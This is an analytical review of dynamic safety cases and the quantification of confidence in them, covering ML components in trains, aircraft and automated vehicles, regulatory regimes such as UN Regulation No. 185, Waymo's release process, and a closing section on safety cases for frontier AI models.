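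*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes a process in which software automatically checks for changes, fetches the datasets, trains the network, evaluates and verifies it, and publishes the result. The software then runs the new version through simulated scenarios. Tests on the train's hardware follow. In the field, the new version first runs in shadow mode, processing live data without controlling the train. It then drives the train in further field tests. An independent assessor has to accept the safety case before the new version enters service.

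Software can add many of the test results to the case automatically, including robustness tests and checks on the training data. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) explains that experts still have to interpret some of the data-quality charts and that software cannot replace design reviews. Of 22 safety concerns about AI, the project could not show that it had dealt with four: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty, and drift in the data. The last is a serious shortcoming in a process driven by operating records, because a drift detector should help the team recognise when it needs a new version. The project had not yet applied one to its train.

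The safety target is a miss rate of 1%, which the project considers about as good as a human driver. By the 3 ÷ p rule, each version would have to get through about 300 independent scenarios without a miss to show this at 95% confidence. Frequent releases weaken that test. If a team tried 20 versions that each missed just over 1% of obstacles, there would be nearly a two-in-three chance that at least one passed. Scenes that the old version got wrong are valuable training data, but the team cannot also use them as independent tests of the new version.

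Repeating the whole assessment for every version would be expensive, so engineers need to find out which claims a change affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes starting with the evidence in the GSN diagram and checking which items are still valid. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed procedure, in which engineers tag goals with their monitors, the minimum acceptable confidence and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence. The software reopens a goal if confidence drops below the minimum or a monitored assumption fails.

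Before a release, engineers collect the reopened goals, operating logs and system changes. They classify each affected goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain goals by proof, simulation or manual review, considering cost and importance to safety.

If the taxiing aircraft's developers retrain its network on images with shadows, the test results in Sn1 describe the old network, so G2 is open again. The simulation results in Sn2 can stay, because G3 only concerns how the controller behaves when the estimates are accurate. The 24 successes of perception failover may no longer apply, since the new network might fail in ways that the barrier's tests did not include. Zeller and colleagues list the reuse of earlier assessment results as an open problem. Tags cannot solve it, because somebody still has to argue that the new version is similar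 enough to the old one.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that works at design time. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. When an engineer saves a change to the list of required properties, a plugin checks the properties against a probabilistic model of the robot and regenerates the GSN argument from the results. Engineers still insert the tags by hand.

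Generating the argument automatically avoids copying errors, but it can reproduce a mistake in every release. The argument's top goal is that the model satisfies the listed properties, so the argument would still look complete if someone deleted a difficult property.

One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into Caution mode. Its formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that failed to enter Caution mode at the first warning but entered it at the second would still satisfy the formula. The plugin would renew the evidence for the formula after every change, and only a person comparing the formula with the claim would notice that the formula is weaker.

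## Checking whether the confidence figures deserve trust

Software that recalculates confidence after every release repeats any fault in its method each time. Researchers have mostly looked for such faults by testing the method on arguments where the right answer is roughly obvious. They have less often compared the method's figures with what later happens to the system.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

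*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines 12 methods from 15 papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, and one uses weighted averages. *Safety Science* published a version of the review in 2017.

They first tried to reproduce each method's own worked example. Then they altered the example until the right answer was obvious, keeping the original weights and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way, because two of the papers had no worked example and Hobbs and Lloyd's example was unsuitable for altering.

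Graydon and Holloway give a counterexample to a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which rates how sufficient each item of evidence is and averages the ratings across hazards. They applied the method to a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, shows that the system eliminates 20 of them, and tests and a failure analysis cover the last. If each proof has a sufficiency of 0.80, the claim that the system deals with every hazard scores 0.801.

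Cutting the sufficiency of one proof to 0.05 and raising its insufficiency to 0.90 lowered confidence in the top claim only to 0.765, and the method still accepted the argument. Those values are strong evidence that the hazard is still there. Each hazard has a weight of 1/21, so a drop of 0.75 for one hazard lowers confidence in the top claim by only 0.75 ÷ 21, or about 0.036, even though the claim is false if one hazard remains.

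Next, they relabelled the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the figure dropped to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable. This looks like a mistake, because 0.079 comes from dividing by 21 hazards when only three are left. The method's formula gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of about 0.07, so the method would probably still accept the argument. The objection is weaker but still holds, since relabelling alone lowers the figure from 0.765 to 0.555.

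Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng for the argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards. One of the inputs is confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

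Someone almost certain that the list is incomplete would still be 86% confident in the system. Confidence in the top claim falls linearly, by less than half a percentage point for each ten-point drop in confidence in the list. The network gives completeness little weight, although the whole argument depends on it.

Some of the other faults are easier to see and need no arithmetic. For example, Nair and colleagues ask in a questionnaire whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log. The answer would get full marks even if that information showed the people were incompetent.

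A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could be accurate in most cases, but expect its proponents to show this with experiments or historical studies. They also reject the argument that some figure is better than none, because readers may trust a number more than an equally doubtful verdict in words. Their demand is fair when the figure will decide whether a system enters service. Reviewers need to catch a single neglected hazard among many well-handled ones, and such cases are not unusual.

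### Which faults later methods fix

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. They also rely less on the numbers. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the assurance-case tool CLARISSA, requires a sound argument first and keeps the numbers out of the overall decision. This concedes a good deal to Graydon and Holloway, who object mainly to using such figures to approve systems.

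The soundness rule deals with the incomplete hazard list. If nobody trusts the list, the argument is unsound and gets no number at all.

The simplest version of the method adds up the doubts, which also keeps weak evidence from being hidden. If the doubt about each of 21 hazards is 0.01, the total is 0.21. If the doubt about one of them then rises to 0.95, the total exceeds 1 and no confidence remains.

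Relabelling is harder to deal with. Treating 19 of the hazards as one, with a doubt of 0.01, would cut the total from 0.21 to 0.03. The assessor has to decide whether the 19 doubts are separate or one shared doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby provide different rules for different degrees of dependence, but the assessor still has to choose which rule applies.

Diemert tested the built-in rules of Certus, his language for expressing confidence in words, for similar faults. His stability test made arguments deeper and wider while giving every item of evidence the same rating, and Certus always returned that rating. A Bayesian network with full weights gave the top-level claim a confidence of 0.59 when five items of evidence rated 0.9 all had to hold, and 0.97 when any one of five items rated 0.5 was enough.

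He counts this stability in favour of Certus, but the rules were bound to pass the test, because the average, minimum and maximum of identical ratings all equal that rating. The network's 0.59 is correct if the five claims are independent, because 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.59.

Unequal ratings bring the faults back. Suppose 20 of 21 hazards are rated "very high" and one is rated "reject", which means that the system certainly fails to control it. On the scale from −4 to +4, FUSE, the averaging rule in Certus, gives

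(20 × 3 − 4) ÷ 21 ≈ 2.7

It rounds this down to 2, or "high". If the assessor treats 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one, the same evidence gives (3 − 4 + 3) ÷ 3, which rounds down to 0, or "uncertain". FUSE therefore hides the uncontrolled hazard and depends on how the assessor groups the others. The minimum rule avoids both problems because it returns "reject" in both cases.

Diemert's sensitivity tests could not reveal this because they used steps with only two supporting claims, where one bad rating has a large effect. The tests were otherwise thorough, varying the ratings across all nine levels for each of nine built-in rules. Belief moved in the right direction when he weakened evidence, added a defeater or resolved one, except where a rule is designed not to respond to a change. For example, the minimum rule depends only on the lowest rating.

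The choice of rule matters because Socrates, the commercial tool he used, applies FUSE to every step unless its author chooses another rule. Certus can fix the hidden evidence problem, but only if the author notices that every claim in a step is necessary and selects the minimum.

### The ventilator case study

Diemert also applied Certus to a larger argument, part of the safety case for gVent, a cheap ventilator that uses gravity to pressurise air. A group at the University of British Columbia designed gVent during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the project ended in 2022 with a prototype. The part he used deals with sustained excess pressure and has about 155 nodes. He required a belief of at least "high" in the top claim before deployment.

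His first attempt fell short of what he needed because the case for a prototype contained too little evidence. He then imagined more evidence, such as unit tests and a code inspection, and made up the ratings for all the evidence, which raised confidence in the top claim to "high". This was a sensible way to take the demonstration as far as deployment, but the result doesn't show whether the ventilator was safe or Certus was accurate.

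The field data were also invented, for a scenario in which hospitals run 100 ventilators for half of each day. One out-of-memory error in 108,000 hours exceeded the limit of one per million hours, and belief in the top claim dropped to "skeptical". Diemert then imagined fixing the software and releasing the new version with only some of the evidence renewed. Belief in the top claim fell to "reject" without the system test report and to "uncertain" without the code inspection. It returned to "high" when all the evidence was renewed.

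A warning or a missing report can therefore affect the top of a fairly large argument, which improves on a method that barely reacts. But he wrote the rules that produced these reactions, including one that rates a missing report as "reject". The warning limit is also very strict for such a small fleet. The ventilators would need more than two years to run for a million hours in total, and any error before then would break the limit. Software that failed at exactly the permitted rate would have a 63% chance of breaking it in that time.

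### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, who often used checklists, as well as peer review and defeaters, to gain confidence. They generally preferred qualitative methods and had reservations about quantitative ones.

Besides the familiar complaints about effort and guidance, the interviewees cited subjective inputs and hard-to-interpret results as barriers. Some also doubted whether the methods could be trusted. Nineteen interviews are enough to identify the reasons for this reluctance, but not to measure how common each reason is. Better software could reduce the extra work and perhaps supply some of the guidance, but it would not give anyone a reason to believe the results.

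BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, reports that it prepared assurance cases in six different years between 2010 and 2016, using both GSN and a Bayesian network each time, and that the cases satisfied its auditors. This shows that a company can use such a network in its normal work, but an auditor's approval does not prove that the probabilities are accurate.

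### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway doubted that some methods would be practical for a full-sized case. One method requires a supporting argument of at least 51 elements for every item of evidence, so a case with 132 items would need more than 6,700 extra elements.

In June 2026, Diemert and Weber published a model of the effort involved. They count the decisions a user has to make and multiply by an assumed time for each. Their typical case, whose size they based on six published arguments, has about 350 nodes, with roughly 226 claims and 132 items of evidence. They assume that software defaults reduce the work in four out of five steps.

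| Method | Decisions, with defaults | Hours, with defaults | Hours, with every setting made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 34 |

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they chose the times by intuition, allowing five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument. The estimate of 270 hours for Certus is based on the user writing out every combination of ratings, which its built-in rules are meant to avoid.

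Most of the result comes from the assumed times. Rating 132 items at five minutes each takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus, and that time doesn't depend on how Certus combines confidence. Certus takes only about 45 minutes less than the Bayesian network, a difference far too small to matter when the inputs are this rough.

Dempster-Shafer takes so much longer mainly because its users give two answers about each item, a decision and their confidence in it, and the model includes five minutes for each answer. But an expert who has just read a test report and made a decision needs little extra time to rate their confidence. If that rating took 30 seconds, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 16.

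The ventilator study offers a rough comparison. Diemert made about 144 decisions in around four hours, or 100 seconds each, while the model's average for Certus is about two minutes. However, he was the only assessor, had designed the method, and had made up some of the evidence he was rating. Someone reading real test reports would probably need longer. Diemert also works for Critical Systems Labs, which sells Socrates, and this is another reason to want timings from independent users.

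### Comparing confidence with later results

Ruchkin and colleagues could calibrate their run-time monitors because they could see in a simulator when each assumption failed. They matched the monitors' stated confidence in each assumption to how often it held.

The evidence for whole arguments is much thinner. Neither Graydon and Holloway's review nor Diemert's thesis reports a study that compares the confidence in a safety case with the system's later failures, or one in which experienced assessors, working independently, judged the same complete arguments as the method. Diemert lists user studies of Certus as future work.

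The closest the review comes to such a check is an experiment by Cyra and Górski, in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-level scale. When the same student rated the same step twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 levels. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 levels, so it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with themselves. That is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters, and the students' ratings could have been wrong.

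In a survey by Nair and colleagues, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The survey collected opinions about the proposal and did not test the method's accuracy.

Better studies are difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Refuting a top claim about one accident per million operations could take years of operation. Claims lower in the argument, such as "the network's estimates are accurate enough", are easier to check.

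Suppose several companies pooled 200 such claims, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and checked them against later tests and field records. If the figures were well calibrated, about 20 claims would turn out false, and the number would usually fall between 12 and 28. Forty false claims would show that the figures were too high. The claims would have to come from many projects, since claims within one project often fail together. Someone would also have to look for the false claims, because they can go unnoticed for years.

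Graydon and Holloway suggest two easier tests. Several people could apply the method to the same argument, or several teams could write their own arguments for the same system. The figures within each test should be similar. These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them does not show that a method is accurate, because one that always returned "medium" would also pass.

### A reviewer's checklist

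A reviewer who has no calibration record for a method can still test the case in front of them.

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Double-counted evidence | Confidence rises after the team adds a report that uses the same simulator, dataset or specification as an earlier one | Trace each item to its source, merge the items that share one, and recalculate |
| Too little reaction to key evidence | The top figure hardly moves when an essential item is missing or contradicts its claim | Remove each important item in turn, then set it to full disbelief |
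| Default weights that decide the result | Many steps still have the software's settings, and the case fails under another reasonable setting | Recalculate with a rule that suits each step, such as the minimum where every claim is necessary |
| False precision | The result has more digits than the judgements behind it can support | Raise and lower the expert inputs by a plausible amount and report the range |
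| Numbers adjusted until they pass | Ratings, weights or the threshold change without new evidence, and the result ends up just above the threshold | Compare saved versions and ask for the reason behind each change |

If two independent tests support the same claim, losing one should change the confidence figure only slightly. For the 21 hazards, though, such a small change is a fault, because evidence about one hazard cannot make up for missing evidence about another.

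When Diemert applied Certus to 14 fragments of published arguments, he kept the default averaging rule for 59 of 110 steps. Most of those 59 steps had only one supporting claim, so averaging changed nothing. A reviewer can save time by starting with the steps that have several.

In the toy argument for the taxiing aircraft, judgements of 0.95 and 0.90 multiply to 0.855, just above the threshold of 0.85. If each judgement could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.95, so the aircraft has not clearly passed.

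The Certus method has teams set the threshold before they rate the evidence, because Diemert expects pressure to choose one just below the result. Teams can still raise their ratings to meet a fixed threshold, so the reviewer needs the earlier versions of the case as well as the final one. A higher rating is easy to justify after a new test, but it needs a very good explanation if it appeared the day after the case failed and the evidence had not changed.

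## Getting the case accepted by a regulator

A safety case that passes all of a reviewer's checks may still need to be accepted by someone with legal authority, who differs by vehicle and country. None of the regimes below requires developers to calculate how much confidence the safety argument deserves. Where a regime includes a number, it is a target for the system's maximum failure rate.

| Regime | Is a safety case compulsory? | Duties in service | Numerical safety target | Who approves an update? |
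|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Yes, for developers who adopt the standard | Keep the case current and monitor its claims | The developer chooses | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI components, for developers who adopt it | Monitor the AI components | The developer chooses | The developer |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes | Monitor the vehicles and report safety events | None; the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver | The authority that approved the vehicle, if the update affects the approval |
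| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The Act leaves this to regulations | Keep meeting the legal test for self-driving | None; the benchmark is a careful and competent human driver | The Act leaves this to regulations |
| US federal policy for cars | No | Report certain crashes | None yet | The manufacturer, unless an exemption sets limits that the update would exceed |
| Civil airliners | Usually not | Keep the aircraft airworthy | Yes, for each class of failure | The aviation authority, or an organisation acting under its approval |

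### The voluntary standards

UL 4600, which reached its third edition in 2023, lists many matters for developers to consider but lets them choose the technology. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) builds on UL 4600 with a template for "live safety cases", in which links always lead to the newest test results and software identifies which claims a change affects.

Wagner and Carlan want every safety performance indicator to be within its threshold when a vehicle enters service, but they acknowledge that there will be too little data by then to be confident that they all are. The decision to release the vehicle therefore has to rest on careful engineering, testing, a good safety culture and a commitment to act on feedback. They also warn developers not to set low standards at launch because later updates will fix the bugs. If an indicator shows that a claim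 is false, the response may have to include grounding the fleet.

That is a reasonable way to decide with limited evidence, but whoever accepts such a case is relying on a forecast. It makes little sense to grant permission without later checking whether the forecast holds.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers the data, training, testing and operational monitoring of AI components in road vehicles. Developers who use it combine the results in an assurance argument. The standard does not set up an authority that can refuse a release.

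### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to make it law.

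Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object. Stopping the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the 62 parties, which is at least 13. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so the rules will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

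According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and submit a safety case. The approval authority reviews the case and audits the manufacturer's choice of driving scenarios. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

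The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure for this. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they had applied the benchmark. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), they could compare the vehicle with a reference driver or assess its behaviour. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two manufacturers could both meet the benchmark with results that nobody can compare.

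An assessor therefore has a lot of discretion, and a poor review affects more than one country because countries in the type-approval system recognise each other's decisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a January 2026 meeting at which the Swiss delegate asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A manufacturer with a weak argument thus has a reason to look for a lenient authority.

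The text also has gaps. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An assessor who encounters one of these gaps has to decide what evidence would be enough.

Indicators may eventually give authorities more uniform evidence to review. The European Commission tested two of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 and time 0.832 for telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. These are good scores for recognising a crash, but they don't show that a fleet whose average distance shrinks this month will crash more often next month. A regulator would want to know that before treating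 distance as an early warning.

GlobalAutoRegs describes another proposed amendment to the guidance, under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but need not find something to correct each time. This is sensible, since some crashes are entirely another driver's fault. The authority should still see the reason for taking no action because, like the reason for dismissing a defeater, it may stop being true.

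### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, ministers can authorise a vehicle that passes a legal test for driving itself. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must then make sure the vehicle continues to pass. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the contents of an application to later regulations, but the Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had recommended that applicants submit a safety case. In 2025 the government said the full scheme would take effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

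American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves a car's software before sale. The United States voted for the global regulation, but its carmakers do not have to follow it. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that a country that signs up should start the process of adopting some or all of such a regulation, and explain in writing if it cannot.

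A safety case would be hard to turn into an American vehicle standard. The law requires such standards to be objective, and manufacturers must be able to make sure their vehicles pass, but two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance standards that would meet the legal requirement, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports an early notice on performance assessments in the government's July agenda. Safety cases appear instead among the possible chapters of NHTSA's new voluntary guidance, on which the public can comment until July 2027. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* lists safety standards among the questions Congress has not settled, along with how far federal law should override the states.

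For now, federal oversight mostly begins after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025. This count doesn't include miles driven, so it can't show the crash rate. The reports are more useful as leads, and together with reports on driver-assistance systems, they contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls in about a year.

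Recalls can be small and fast. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 105 driving systems because the software could fail to detect heavy smoke and drive into an emergency scene. Zoox had already updated the software (NHTSA, 2026). An engineer would describe the update as repairing a claim in a safety case, but American law did not require Zoox to have a safety case or get one reviewed before making the repair.

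### Why aviation relies on process

Airliner certification limits catastrophic failures of the aircraft's systems to one per billion flight hours, and less severe failures to one per ten million or one per hundred thousand hours, depending on severity. For hardware, analysts can check these limits by adding up the failure rates of parts.

Software fails when the aircraft meets conditions that trigger a design mistake, not because parts wear out. Testing alone cannot show that such failures are rare enough. The authorities therefore use the severity of the possible failure to decide how demanding the development process must be, instead of having developers estimate the probability that the software will fail. The most critical code must meet the 71 objectives of DO-178C. The numerical target determines which process developers follow, but following that process does not prove that the software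 meets the target.

The arrangement depends on tracing every line of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, whose behaviour comes mainly from its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded in a 2024 concept paper with "learning assurance", a further set of objectives for data, training and testing. The paper covers networks frozen before approval and excludes those that keep learning in service. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

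In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning. It intends to proceed step by step, starting with simpler and less critical uses.

A frozen network can still have a dynamic assurance case, because new data can change the confidence in the network or the conditions in which it is allowed to run. But retraining the network would produce a different design, and the developer would have to satisfy the authority again. This is slow, though it is also the safer default for a network that steers an aircraft.

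### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published more about its release decisions than most developers. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes a safety case whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, in how the vehicle behaves on the road and in how the company runs the service. Reviewers then judge whether the arguments and evidence are credible.

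A second paper from the company, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), turns the case into a procedure for each new software version. The version has to meet acceptance criteria that include hazard analysis, cybersecurity, collision avoidance in tests and predicted collision risk on the road. Managers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The criteria aren't combined into one score, so a low predicted crash rate cannot make up for a security flaw.

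A developer can compare its software with a reference driver. In its collision tests, Waymo uses a model of a person who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The comparison is demanding because few real drivers are as attentive as the model, but it covers only the crashes selected for reconstruction.

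Waymo also compares its record on the road with human crash rates in the same areas. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark (95% interval: 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because the cars had only two such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 13. By September 2025 the cars had driven more than 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%.

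This is strong evidence about injuries, and no structured argument could replace it. But deaths are too rare to support a comparison over 127 million miles. At the average American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths in that distance.

The record also combines data from many software versions. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of serious-injury crashes, from 2 to 4 in 56.7 million miles. It would have a 70% chance of no such crash in its first 5 million miles, compared with 84% for the old version. Crash statistics would take far too long to reveal the problem, so Waymo has to catch it with the criteria it applies before release.

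Some dangers barely show up in crash statistics. A car that delays an ambulance may not hit anything, so the delay would not raise its company's crash rate. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems about vehicles that had blocked ambulances, driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and smoke. The agency found a "clear pattern", which it called a functional insufficiency and not a rare exception (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026).

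A structured argument can include a claim about emergency scenes, with its own tests and indicator, but only if an author thinks of it. The letter suggests that several developers either did not think of it or were satisfied too easily. A regulator therefore needs the argument to see what the developer considered, the crash record to see how the fleet has performed, and complaints from people such as firefighters to find problems that appear in neither.

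### Approving changes in advance

A type approval or an aircraft certificate applies to a design at one moment. But developers of automated vehicles may change the software every few weeks, and the confidence figures in a dynamic assurance case can change every day. No authority has the staff to review the whole case that often. Diemert asks whether people are confident in the claims of "this version of the case".

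Regulators could sort updates by their effect. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, already requires manufacturers to work out whether a change affects anything an authority approved and, if so, to go back to that authority. This works well for a new radio menu but is much less useful for a retrained neural network, which can change the vehicle's behaviour in any situation.

NHTSA regulates where and how a vehicle runs. Vehicles without manual controls may need an exemption from federal standards, and the agency found that fixing the conditions for a vehicle's whole life was often impractical when its abilities keep changing. It now grants the exemption on the permanent condition that the manufacturer follows a separate "operational authorization", which the agency can revise much more quickly. A service might begin at low speed in one district and later get permission to cover a city.

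Zoox received such an exemption on 30 July 2026, about three weeks after reporting its smoke recall. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The U.S. Department of Transportation expects the authorizations to expand as the technology matures.

This is the most practical arrangement offered so far, because the regulator can widen or narrow the limits without reopening the exemption. But NHTSA's notice sets no test that a software update must pass. If an authorization covers only places, speeds and similar conditions, Zoox could replace the software and the authorization would still apply within those limits, even if the new version drove worse.

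**Approval of the organisation.** At a UN meeting in October 2026, the Netherlands suggested that authorities check a manufacturer's "AI management system", meaning its procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring models in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid re-approving each updated model. This approach would scale to any number of updates, but Diemert's objection to process standards applies, since a well-run company can still release a bad network.

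The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one and what harm the changes could do. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The rule could, in principle, work for the taxiing aircraft. The authority would approve daytime taxiing on runways with a painted centreline. The developer could retrain the network, but not remove emergency braking or lengthen the time before perception failover. Each new network would have to reach a fixed accuracy on images that nobody had used to train or select it, including images with shadows. If the aircraft strayed too often after an update, the owner would have to restore the previous version and tell the authority.

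Computed confidence could be most useful to a regulator here, since a rule that applies without a meeting needs thresholds that software can check. The thresholds should mostly concern claims low in the argument, which a developer can check before each release. The approval would also have to specify how confidence is combined.

The baseline for every update has to be the version that the authority approved. If each update were instead compared with the previous version, with a small tolerance for noise in the tests, small increases in risk could compound. If every daily update raised the accident risk by 1% and passed, the risk would be about 38 times as high after a year. The authority also has to decide in advance how much total change will bring the whole case back for review.

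## Applying the approach to frontier AI models

An authority could approve changes to the taxiing aircraft in advance because the aircraft has one job, in conditions the authority can list in the approval. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, has no fixed job. One customer may use it to draft letters while another lets it write software for an industrial robot.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a frontier model's safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). For a vehicle, the scope is its operational design domain, which engineers can describe by road type, speed and weather. A model's scope also has to cover who uses it, which tools it can operate and how much it may do without human approval.

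The failures that developers fear most are hard to count. Engineers can simulate thousands of aircraft runs and count how many stay within 2 m of the centreline. There is no comparable series of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and it isn't clear what would count as one trial. Developers therefore use less direct arguments. They may argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model has the ability but can be trusted not to use it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

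A model's capabilities also change more often than a vehicle's. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. Further training, different prompts or a new tool can change these capabilities. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know that the supplier has updated it.

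### Which changes reopen the case

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a way to keep safety cases up to date in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024). According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal connects claims to live measurements through safety performance indicators and uses software to help people revise the case as the model changes. Cârlan's team demonstrated it on a template for a cyber-risk argument.

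The cyber argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* can illustrate how a change would spread through a safety case. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it, that the model would not make attackers more effective at familiar kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. The evidence includes a test in which the model scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" at finding vulnerabilities.

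Suppose the developer now gives the model a tool for running code. The old score comes from testing the model without that tool, so the claim that relied on the score becomes unsupported, as does every claim above that one. If a new test puts the model above the apprentice level, the claim about the score is false, and the developer has to change the model or the argument. The branch about new kinds of attack relies on detecting them and shutting the model down, so its evidence may still be valid.

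Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for such updates. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update. The developer supports this claim by arguing that the update followed a change-control procedure, that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline from the previous version, and that the indicators are within limits set in advance. The evidence also includes a record of who approved the revised case.

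The benchmark claim is weaker than it looks because a small test often misses a real difference. If an update raised the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 8%, a comparison using 200 prompts for each version would miss the change about three times in four at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should have to show that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. As with vehicle updates, the baseline should be the approved version rather than simply the previous one.

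### A number for a small cyber argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also tries to calculate confidence in part of the cyber argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The calculation needs two judgements for each step, one on the evidence and one on whether that evidence can be relied on, and a seventh on whether the steps would follow each other without delay.

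If the seven judgements have illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.17 in the claim. Adding the doubts instead gives a total of 1.5, which leaves no confidence. For 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven judgements would need about 99.3% under either method. With 50 such judgements, each would need about 99.9%.

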